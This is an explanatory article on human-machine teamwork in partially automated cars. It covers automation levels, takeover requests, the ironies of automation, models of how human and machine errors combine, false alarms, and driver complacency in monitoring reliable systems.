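# Human and machine driving together when the automation is imperfect

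## What does it mean for a car to drive itself only part of the time?

Driving automation is the hardware and software that steer, brake or accelerate a car for a sustained period, unlike emergency braking, which acts only for a moment. In private cars, the driver still has to watch the road while the automation works, or take over when it reaches a limit, so the safety of the trip depends on the driver and the machine together.

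A driver joins a motorway for a 90-minute trip and switches on the automation. For the first hour, it holds the lane, keeps its distance from the lorry ahead and slows when the traffic slows. The car then reaches roadworks, where cones close one lane and fresh yellow lines cut across the old white ones, and the automation cannot handle the stretch. What should happen in the next few seconds depends on the kind of automation. Knowing who watches the road and who acts when the machine cannot is enough to tell the kinds apart.

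### Who watches, and who acts

Most engineers and regulators use the terms in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a machine that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 cover the cars that drive themselves part of the time.

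In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but it can recognise and respond to only some events on the road, so the driver must watch throughout and handle the rest. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, has a good rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." At roadworks, for example, the driver should have seen the cones and should already be steering, whether or not the car has signalled trouble.

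In conditional automation (Level 3), the car does all the driving under set conditions, including monitoring the road, and the driver may look away. When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it issues a takeover request, which tells the driver to resume control. SAE International requires the driver to be "receptive" to this signal. This is a weaker demand than monitoring, because a person can notice a fire alarm without having watched it. The car must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, while the driver on our motorway looks up from a phone and works out which lane is closing.

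When a car in driverless operation (Level 4) reaches the limits of its abilities and nobody takes over, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre itself, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder and stopping. The person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. The car may still sound an alert as the motorway ends, so that the passenger can drive the last few miles home, but safety does not depend on the passenger responding. SAE International gives an example in which a driverless vehicle meets unannounced roadworks and contacts a remote human, who sends it a new path around them while the vehicle continues to do all the driving.

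All of these systems are designed for certain roads, speeds, weather and other conditions. These operating limits are called the system's operational design domain. One of SAE International's examples is a system for motorways in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Level 3 and Level 4 systems have to detect their limits and work only within them. Level 2 systems do not have to, so a Level 2 car can carry on into roadworks that its system was not designed for.

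The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and no test can establish it. The level describes what the driver is supposed to do, so a driver who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is still officially the person ready to take over. Whether drivers actually do what the level requires has to be observed, and most of the difficulty with imperfect automation arises when they don't.

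### What is on sale in late 2026

A private buyer at the end of 2026 will mostly find partial automation, in increasingly capable forms. BMW's Highway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and suggests lane changes, which they confirm by glancing at the mirror, according to BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Mercedes-Benz has begun rolling out a system for the same speeds that changes lane without the driver's confirmation, at first in Munich, Stuttgart and California, as Business Motoring's *Mercedes-Benz starts hands-free motorway driving rollout* describes. Another Mercedes system follows a whole route through city streets, junctions and traffic lights. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, reports that Mercedes still classes it as Level 2, so the driver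 has to supervise the entire route.

Some carmakers have dropped conditional automation (Level 3) from recent models. Mercedes won the first US approval for a Level 3 system in 2023, but it worked only up to about 40 mph (64 km/h), and the newest S-Class has arrived in the US without it, according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*. BMW charged around €6,000 for a Level 3 option that worked only up to 60 km/h, and dropped it with the latest facelift of the 7 Series. Its development chief, Joachim Post, said too few customers were buying it. The option is expensive because a car that nobody is watching has to handle a fault by itself, which requires duplicate brakes, steering, power supply and control units, plus extra sensors.

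Several carmakers are still working on Level 3. General Motors plans to introduce its "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 driving in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Stelato, a venture of the carmaker BAIC and Huawei, is testing on Chinese highways at up to 120 km/h, roughly twice the speed of the withdrawn German systems (Fakti.bg, *Chinese automaker begins real-world Level 3 autonomous driving tests*).

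Some robotaxis already operate without a driver on public roads. In *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues list trials in Beijing, Wuhan, Dubai, San Francisco and Tokyo, but they found no private car licensed for Level 4. Their review covers papers only up to 2024, so it is a poor guide to the current size of these services. The wait for private cars will probably be long, as Mercedes does not expect to sell a Level 4 car until after 2030.

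BMW's buyers passed over the system that let them look away from the road at 60 km/h. They preferred the one that lets them take their hands off the wheel at 130 km/h but requires them to watch the road. This is slightly perverse, because they have very little to do but must stay attentive while the car covers 36 metres every second.

### How the machine's part comes to an end

Roadworks, like many other things, can end a period of automated driving in more than one way. The important differences for the driver are whether a warning comes and how early.

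The mildest case is an operating limit that the car can detect in advance. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization on drivers' performance with automation, sorts such limits by how much time they leave the driver. A car can announce its motorway exit well ahead. A construction site gives less time, which ISO considers typical of Level 3. A limit that appears only at the edge of sensor range calls for immediate takeover, which is typical of Level 2. The driver has to stop any other activity, look around and be in control before the car reaches the limit. Some limits are not clear-cut. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 car bridges a short stretch of hidden lane lines by following its map or the vehicle in front, and prompts the driver to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

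When the automation fails with a warning, the driver has no time to plan. If a radar sensor fails in a Level 3 car, the car detects the fault, issues a takeover request, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds. At lower levels of automation, the driver may not get those seconds. When a camera fails in a simple lane-steering aid, the aid can switch off at the same moment as it displays the message, so the driver has to steer before working out what went wrong.

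A silent failure is a machine error that comes without warning because the machine has not detected it. In an ISO example similar to our trip, a Level 2 car in a construction zone follows lane markings that no longer apply. The display looks normal and the steering is smooth, so only a driver who is watching and knows where the car should be going can tell that anything is wrong.

SAE International and ISO describe this case differently. SAE reserves "system failure" for malfunctions and excludes a Level 2 system's brief lapses caused by the limits of its design. By that definition, the car heading for the cones may not have failed. ISO groups undetected faults with undetected limits, which makes more sense for the driver, to whom the two look identical.

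The Level 3 definitions more or less assume that the automation will not fail silently. They require the car to recognise all its limits and request help in time. But when the car misreads the scene, nothing triggers a request, and the person who could have caught the mistake may be looking at something else, as Level 3 permits. SAE International does expect a Level 3 driver to respond without a request to a mechanical fault that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre, but a driver can't feel the car misreading a lane marking.

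When the machine's part ends, however that happens, the driver needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters around the car, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. At the roadworks, the driver has to see the cones and the van in the next lane, understand that the two lanes are about to merge, and expect the van not to give way. Drivers gain most of this awareness as they drive, so someone who has spent the last ten miles on e-mail has to build it from nothing while the car keeps moving.

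### The jobs that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before anyone could buy such a car. She was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate what they can and leave him whatever they could not think how to automate, whether or not people are good at it. In a highly automated plant, the two remaining tasks are checking that the machine is working properly and taking over when it isn't.

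Automation makes both checking and taking over harder. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The uneventful part of our motorway trip lasts twice that. She also pointed out that physical skills, especially fine timing, fade without use, and that an operator needs a running picture of what the process is doing, which researchers now call situation awareness. Plant operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get that picture, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this. It also tends to come when something is already wrong, so the out-of-practice person gets a harder than average case.

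Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training people for the rare occasions when they do. Car buyers get almost no such training. Today's drivers do have an advantage that Bainbridge noticed among the first people to supervise automation in plants, who had learned the job by hand and still relied on those skills. Most people who now use a hands-free system learned to drive in an ordinary car, though their children may not.

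In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued that the trouble with automation comes from machines at an "intermediate level of intelligence", which can take over what people used to do but cannot handle every abnormality. His best example is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the growing pull to one side until it could correct no more. By then the crew had no time to work out the cause, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

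Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned that he was having to correct more and more, and somebody would have gone to find out why. Norman blamed the autopilot's failure to provide this running commentary, not automation itself. He concluded that designers should make automation either less intelligent or more intelligent, and in both cases should have it keep people informed.

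Norman later became more pessimistic about cars. In a 2014 keynote, *The Human Side of Automation*, he summed up his old argument that automation was "most dangerous when it was mostly there", because long stretches of correct behaviour teach people to rely on it. He noted that pilots at cruising height usually have minutes to sort out a problem, while a driver may have one or two seconds and much less training. He did welcome full automation, where he did not see this danger.

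Norman's "most dangerous" claim concerns the failures that remain, which catch people unprepared and may be severe. It could be true of a system that still lowers the total number of crashes. Norman observed that aircraft accident rates had fallen as automation spread, and he expected automated cars to reduce accidents too. His claim also relies on case histories, which are good at showing how something goes wrong but poor at showing how often, and one of them was wrong. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) introduced a paper he wrote with Steve Casner and Ed Hutchins, and he later added a correction. The paper had described a 1988 Airbus crash as a fight between crew and automation, when in fact the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly to clear the trees. The error doesn't undermine the general argument, but that argument is about how accidents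 happen and isn't based on measurements of how danger changes with the automation's capability.

### The driver as a component

When an imperfect automated car needs help, the outcome depends on where the driver is looking, where their hands are and how much of the scene they have understood. Its designers have to plan for these things as seriously as for the range of its radar. If the car never needed help, they would have to worry only about its own errors, and the state of the person inside would not matter. SAE International therefore considers driver-monitoring systems useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, because from Level 4 upwards the car can, by definition, bring itself to a safe stop.

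The machine also affects the driver's state. An hour of faultless lane-keeping encourages complacency, which means checking the machine less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A better machine may therefore make the driver less attentive, and a designer who tests the two separately will miss this effect.

Bainbridge had a rough rule for deciding how much to ask of the human. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it. If a failure unfolds within seconds, designers should build a reliable automatic response, or not build the process at all if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A car on a motorway doesn't fit this rule well. Its failures unfold within seconds, but stopping in a live lane is dangerous when traffic is coming up behind at 130 km/h.

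## How do human and machine errors combine?

Suppose that a car's automation misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, we can multiply the two rates, and the pair will miss only 1 hazard in 100,000. Independence means that the driver is no more likely to miss a hazard the machine has missed than any other hazard, and there are good reasons to doubt that this is true on the road.

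### When one cause defeats both

Low sun can wash out a camera's picture and dazzle the driver at the same moment. Suppose, for illustration, that one hazard in ten appears in glare. The camera misses 1% of hazards in ordinary light and 20% in glare, while the driver misses 2% and 30%. Over all hazards, the camera misses 2.9% and the driver 4.8%. Multiplying these averages predicts that both will miss about 14 hazards in 10,000. Multiplying the rates separately for each kind of light gives about 2 joint misses in ordinary light and 60 in glare, a total more than four times the prediction.

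Reliability engineers correct for this by adding a term to the multiplication:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(driver misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two chances of missing rise and fall together from one situation to the next. In the glare example, it is about 48 in 10,000. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the formula to a person working with a computer and noted that the covariance can also be negative, which is what a designer should hope for. Suppose a radar replaces the camera and has the same overall miss rate of 2.9%, but misses only 0.2% of hazards in glare. The radar and the driver would miss the same hazard only about 6 times in 10,000, a tenth of the figure for the camera and driver.

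A machine that drives worse on its own can make a better pair with a human driver if it is good at the things people are bad at. Engineers who train a car to copy good human driving may end up with a machine that struggles in the same situations as its driver, so the pair can do worse even if the machine alone does better.

Even the corrected formula assumes that, within any one scene, the driver's chance of missing the hazard does not depend on what the machine does. This is doubtful, because the driver can feel how the car is moving. When the car starts to brake, it draws the driver's eyes to the road, while a smooth ride suggests that there is nothing to look at.

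### Sorting the driver's failures by what the machine did

Strigini and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in breast cancer screening. Software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Readers are supposed to examine the X-ray unaided before looking at the marks. If they did, a tumour would be missed only when both the reader and the software missed it, and the covariance formula would apply to that part of the task. But nobody can be sure they do this. They may look at the X-ray and the marks together, and may think an unmarked area is safer than it is.

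The researchers therefore dropped the assumption and sorted the human's failures into those that happen when the machine is right and those that happen when it is wrong:

P(human fails) = P(human fails | machine right) × P(machine right) + P(human fails | machine wrong) × P(machine wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". The reader makes the final decision, so the pair fails whenever the reader fails. In this model, the reader fails by sending home a patient who has cancer, and the machine is wrong when it does not mark the signs of the cancer.

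The equation is true by definition, since every human failure belongs in one group or the other. It doesn't require human and machine failures to be independent, so the machine can influence the human in any way. But using it requires measuring the two conditional probabilities with human and machine working together.

The model applies directly to a collision warning, where the machine advises and the driver decides. In partial automation, the machine acts and the driver can step in, so the model's terms need to be redefined. The pair can fail when the machine is right, because the driver disrupts good driving, for example by grabbing the wheel in alarm, or when the machine is wrong, because the driver does not catch the error in time. Errors are also easier to identify in screening, because later tests can show whether a patient had cancer, whereas people can disagree about whether a piece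 of driving was an error.

### Why fixing the common errors may achieve little

Strigini and colleagues illustrated their model with made-up figures of a realistic size. They divided cancers into easy and difficult cases.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in real screening | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| P(machine wrong) | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| P(human fails, given machine right) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
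| P(human fails, given machine wrong) | 0.18 | 0.90 |

For easy cases, the reader's failure rate is 0.14 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.07, or 0.143. For difficult cases, it is 0.40 × 0.59 + 0.90 × 0.41, or 0.605. Weighting the two rates by how common each kind of case is gives 0.189, so the pair misses nearly one cancer in five.

Now suppose the developers can cut the software's errors tenfold, but only on either easy or difficult cases. Improving it on difficult cases lowers the overall failure rate from 0.189 to 0.171, while improving it on easy cases lowers the rate only to 0.187, even though easy cases are nine times as common.

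The explanation lies in how much the machine's errors matter to the human. Strigini and colleagues measure this with an index, t:

t = P(human fails | machine wrong) − P(human fails | machine right)

The index is 0.04 for easy cases and 0.50 for difficult ones. If the software makes 100 fewer errors on easy cases, the readers catch about 4 more cancers, because they were already finding most of the cancers the software missed. If it makes 100 fewer errors on difficult cases, they catch about 50 more.

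With t, the model becomes shorter:

P(human fails) = P(human fails | machine right) + P(machine wrong) × t

Improving the machine can only shrink the last term. The rest is the rate at which people fail even when the machine is right, and it sets a floor on the pair's failure rate. In the X-ray example, the floor is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.166, so flawless software would prevent only about one in eight of the pair's failures. Any further progress would have to come from the readers. Similarly, a perfect collision warning cannot help a driver who hears it and brakes too late.

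For partial automation, the floor consists of failures that drivers cause when the machine is driving correctly, which are probably rare. Improving the machine should therefore be able to reduce failures further here, provided that drivers keep catching the same share of its errors as these become rarer. Strigini and colleagues warned that t may change when the machine does, so their equation is a good guide only to small improvements.

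Averages can mislead as well. In the X-ray example, the software is wrong in 10.4% of all cases, and t averages 0.086. Putting these two averages into the short equation gives a failure rate of 0.175 instead of 0.189, because the software is wrong most often in the cases where the reader most needs it. Similarly, a car's average error rate per mile does not show whether the errors happen on empty straights, where the driver has time to correct them, or at the entrance to roadworks.

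A large t can occur even when the machine does not influence the human. Suppose a researcher treats night driving as one class of situation, although it includes both lit streets and unlit lanes. If driver and machine both do well on the streets and badly on the lanes, their failures will tend to coincide even if the driver never notices what the machine is doing. Strigini and colleagues admitted that distinguishing this effect from the machine's influence could take more trials than anyone can run.

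The example also shows why a result from a trial may not hold in the field. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the same readers with the same software would fail in 0.235 of cases, not 0.189. Reweighting the two kinds of case corrects for this, but not for a change in people's behaviour. Fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, but trials include a far higher proportion to save time, and readers who expect to find a cancer may look harder. Driving simulators raise the same problem, because researchers cannot wait months for the automation to make a mistake.

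### Do real pairs do as well as they could?

If a person could always tell when the machine was wrong, and knew the right answer, they would step in only then, and the pair would perform better than either alone. Most experiments on whether people come close to this use decision aids, which give advice and leave the choice to the human.

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon asked how unreliable an aid can be before people would do better without it. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly harmed or made no clear difference. Reliability here means the share of an aid's alarms and silences that are right. The line they fitted crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77, according to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012).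 In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 0.75 and added that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid when they would do better to ignore it.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of a simple score. They found a similar threshold of 0.65, but the interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Only 2 of their 12 studies showed any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, which people did alongside a more important one. Without those two studies, the analysis would have found no threshold. The figure of 0.70 is therefore only a rough summary of a small literature.

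The threshold also transfers badly to cars, because whether a system meets it depends on how many of its correct silences are counted. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible collisions. It passed their threshold when they counted every pair of aircraft for which it had correctly stayed silent, and failed when they counted none. In a car, a collision warning with a broken speaker would be right almost all the time, since an ordinary drive almost never calls for a warning. A threshold for advice also can't be applied to control, because a car that steered correctly 70% of the time would leave the road within the first minute.

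Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared real human-machine pairs with ideal ones. Participants judged whether blue or orange dominated in images of random dots, where the ratio of the two colours was about 52 to 48. Before each image, an automated aid gave its answer, and the participants knew that it was right 93% of the time. They got about 84% right on their own and about 90% with the aid, but would have got about 93% by always copying its answer.

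An ideal pair would have beaten the aid too. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from background noise, measures an observer's sensitivity as d′ ("d-prime"). This is the distance between the typical evidence for the two possible answers, in standard deviations. If two observers err independently and each opinion gets the weight that its accuracy deserves, their joint sensitivity is:

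d′(pair) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

The aid had a d′ of 3, and a typical participant had about 2. An ideal pair would therefore reach about 3.6, or roughly 96% correct answers. Across three experiments with just over 100 people, the real pairs fell short of the ideal by one unit of d′.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven rules for combining two opinions. The participants did worse than if the less accurate partner had always given way, but better than if they had tossed a coin at each disagreement. Their overall accuracy was closest to that of someone who follows the aid 93% of the time and otherwise goes their own way, but the pattern of their answers didn't fit this rule. Bartlett and McCarley tentatively concluded that people lean towards the aid's answer, but too little. On average, the participants leaned about half as far as they should have.

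Telling people how strong the aid's evidence was did not fix this. In two of the experiments, the aid displayed a number showing the strength of its evidence, and people did no better than when it gave only an answer. In later experiments for the thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, the aid expressed its output as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or words, and people still used it very inefficiently. The difficulty of combining two judgements doesn't fully explain this, because in the research behind *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, pairs of people pooled their judgements much more efficiently than people did with an aid of similar quality to the one in the dot experiments.

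These participants trusted a good machine too little, while the usual worry is that drivers trust an imperfect one too much. But the conditions were very different. The participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and they saw the aid fail about 7 times in 100 trials, while a driver can go weeks without seeing a failure. The dot experiments show that people are poor at combining their own judgement with a machine's, even under favourable conditions, but they can't show whether drivers will trust the machine too much or too little.

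The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap in average performance divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

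The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example of each from a single research team, which used the same design for several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, plausibly, that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine.

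How much of this applies to driving is debatable. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, usually with no need to act within seconds. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of the variation. They excluded tasks that either the human or the AI could not do alone, and today's partial automation cannot complete a trip alone. For a buyer deciding whether to switch it on, the relevant comparison is with an unaided driver, and in the meta-analysis, people using AI did clearly better on average than people working alone. The comparison with the better of the two, human or AI, becomes important once a car can drive without human help, because a driver who can still intervene might then make its driving worse.

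The conditional-probability model gives a test for when a human supervisor improves on the machine. The errors the human rescues must outnumber the correct actions the human spoils:

P(machine wrong) × P(human corrects | machine wrong) > P(machine right) × P(human spoils | machine right)

As the machine improves, a human supervisor is less likely to reduce the total number of errors, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. If a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, a supervisor who catches every error but spoils one correct decision in 500 roughly doubles the number of errors. On the road, however, a needless touch of the brake usually does no harm, while an uncaught error can kill, so a driver may be well worth having even if they introduce more errors than they correct.

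### Misses and false alarms

A collision warning can miss a hazard, such as a stationary lorry that the car is closing on, or give a false alarm, such as sounding at a parked car on the outside of a bend. Requiring less evidence before the warning sounds reduces misses but increases false alarms. Most designers require little evidence because they assume that a miss is worse.

People respond differently to false alarms and misses. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and carrying on as normal when there is no alarm "reliance". On the simplest account, false alarms reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance, so that people keep checking for themselves and have less attention for other things.

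*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this account on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and reported when its needle left the safe range. Some had no aid and some had a perfect alarm. The rest had an alarm that was right in 60% of trials. Its errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another.

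False alarms impaired students' performance more than missed failures did. Students took 0.82 seconds on average to report a failure with no aid, 0.88 seconds with the alarm that missed failures, and 1.91 seconds with the one that gave false alarms. The false-alarm group was also the worst at telling real failures from normal readings, with a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the group whose alarm missed failures and 3.03 for the group with no aid. Even when the alarm correctly signalled a failure, students who had learned to expect false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond. Those whose alarm was prone to misses took 0.37 seconds, because they knew it sounded only for real failures.

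False alarms also hurt performance when the alarm is silent, which the simple account does not predict. During these quiet periods, students whose alarm gave false alarms but never missed a failure kept the target centred less well than students with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people stop trusting the system altogether, while misses are easier to overlook.

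Wickens and Colcombe concluded nearly the opposite. In their experiments, student pilots did a tracking task while a display that was about 75% reliable warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. When the threshold for a warning was lower, so that false alarms outnumbered misses by 4 to 1, the pilots complied less readily, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe considered the extra false alarms justified.

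The difference may be due to how often false alarms occurred. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the error-prone alarm sounded in 80% of the trials in which nothing was wrong, compared with 47% in the simplest version of the experiment with pilots. The gauge was also unusually tiring to check. Neither study supports a general rule that one kind of error is worse, but both found that frequent false alarms make people slower or less willing to act on a warning.

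A high share of false alarms is hard to avoid in cars because real collision threats are so rare. Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 is a real threat, and a warning system detects 99% of real threats and sounds for only 1 in 1,000 harmless encounters. In a million encounters, it will sound for 99 real threats and about 1,000 harmless events. It classifies 99.9% of encounters correctly, but only about 9% of its alarms signal real threats. Wickens and Colcombe note that, for the same reason, well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems for air traffic controllers.

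The studies that Rein and colleagues collected include a 2000 experiment by Lehto and colleagues, which tested a warning system with experienced drivers. One setting caught every hazard, but only 56% of its alarms were real. Another caught 89% of hazards and gave no false alarms. Drivers did better with either setting than without warnings, and the setting without false alarms helped more, with an effect of 1.69 standard deviations against 1.07. This is a single experiment, and the type of error may not fully explain the difference, because the better setting was also more reliable overall.

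Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and found that, on average, people follow alarms without checking more often when a larger share of the alarms is real, and accept silence more often when silence is more often right. But individuals differ widely. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 trials with an alarm for threats in photographs. About 70% of its alarms were real, which the students had to find out for themselves. By the last quarter of the trials, the students followed an average of 54% of alarms without checking, but about 15 of them followed nearly every alarm unchecked, and about as many almost never did so.

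Two drivers with the same collision warning could differ just as much. If one brakes whenever it sounds and never otherwise, t is close to 1, and whether that driver brakes depends entirely on the warning. A better sensor would make no difference to a driver who ignores the warning, for whom t is zero.

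## Why do people miss more machine errors when errors are rare?

Strigini and colleagues warned that their equation predicts well only while people keep responding to the machine's errors as they did before. Drivers will probably respond differently when errors become rarer, because their attention drifts, they check the machine less often, they lose track of what is happening on the road, and their skills may fade. Attention can drift within minutes, but skills take months or years to fade, so a short experiment can test only some of these explanations.

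### Attention drifts when nothing happens

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. In his best-known test, people watched a hand tick round a blank clock face and reported its rare jumps of two steps instead of one. They caught fewer jumps as time went on, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, a study of attention in partially automated driving, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes.

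The decline is more likely when a task is long and undemanding and the signals are rare, as when a driver watches a car keep its lane. But *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* also lists sustained high workload as a cause. These causes seem contradictory, but they fit two different explanations. One is that a dull task gives the mind too little to do, and the other is that continuous watching is hard work and tires people out. If the driver is bored, the remedy is more to do, whereas a tired driver needs rest.

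Mackworth's signals came about a dozen times in half an hour, while the driver of a good Level 2 car may wait weeks for a dangerous error. His results show that attention declines, but not how far it would fall when errors are that rare. Attention also lapses in ordinary driving. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research, attributes almost a third of fatal road accidents to inattention.

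Boredom may not be the whole explanation, because drivers' mental workload doesn't clearly fall when they switch on the automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving. It also found that drivers using partial automation were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as texting or adjusting the radio. Perhaps drivers fill the time that automation frees, so their total workload stays about the same. But questionnaires, heart rate and reaction tests often give different results for workload, so the average could also hide real increases and decreases.

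### People check a reliable machine less

Someone with several things to do has to decide how often to look at each. According to Parasuraman and Riley, how well people monitor a machine depends partly on their workload and on how reliable and consistent the machine is.

In the classic experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), forty people took part in 30-minute sessions of a simulated flight. In the main experiment, they kept a target centred and managed the fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which the participants had to catch themselves. For some people it corrected the same share of faults throughout, while for others its reliability alternated between high and low. People caught about 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant.

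When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the system's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The poor performance therefore depended on having something else to do. A Level 2 driver's only official task is to supervise the automation, but the studies that Vasta and Biondi collected suggest that many drivers do other things as well.

These well-known experiments provide only limited evidence about rare errors because they compared constant with changing reliability, and in both conditions the system failed far more often than the automation in any car on sale. People seem to stop checking when reliability is constant, but we can only guess how much more they would relax if failures came months apart.

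A good record also affects how people interpret the errors they see. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. The aid started out right either 75% or 90% of the time, and in some runs its accuracy then dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants pressed a button if they thought the aid had got worse. After 100 screens, they had an even chance of reporting an estimated drop of 2.5 points if the aid had started at 75%, and 4.6 points if it had started at 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that people with the better aid dismissed early errors as chance.

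The fitted curves suggest that when neither aid had got worse, a typical participant would report a decline about 31% of the time with the weaker aid, but only 9% of the time with the better one. For a 10-point drop, the figures are 91% and 94%. So people were less likely to report small declines in the better aid, but they also reported fewer declines that had not happened and noticed large ones at least as often.

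### Can it be rational to check less?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure does not prove "complacency", a word that suggests the person is at fault. Someone with several tasks cannot watch one display all the time, so even a person who checks it as often as they should will miss some failures that happen between checks. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and then show that they checked less often. A low detection rate, such as the 33% in the flight simulation, is not enough.

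A simple model shows how the right amount of checking depends on the error rate. Suppose errors arise r times a minute and last until someone notices them. Every minute of unnoticed error costs k, and every check costs c in effort and in time lost to other work. A person who checks every T minutes leaves an error unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is:

cost = c/T + r × k × T/2

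The cost is lowest when:

T = √(2c / (r × k))

If errors become 100 times rarer, a supervisor's best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. Each error then goes unnoticed for ten times as long, but the total time spent in error still falls to a tenth. A supervisor who checks less often for this reason catches each error more slowly but is not complacent, and the human and machine perform better together than they did when errors were more common.

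Drivers have less time to catch an error, because it can become a crash within two or three seconds, so their choice is closer to watching or not watching. Suppose a driver thinks watching is worth the effort only if the car would otherwise crash at least once every 5,000 miles. The driver misses 1% of the machine's dangerous errors when watching and all of them when looking at a phone. With a machine that would crash every 4,000 miles, the driver watches, and the car crashes once every 400,000 miles. With a machine that would crash every 6,000 miles, the driver looks at the phone, and the car crashes once every 6,000 miles. The driver has weighed effort against risk in the same way both times, but crashes are about 67 times as frequent with the better machine. People in other cars share this risk without having a say in the driver's decision.

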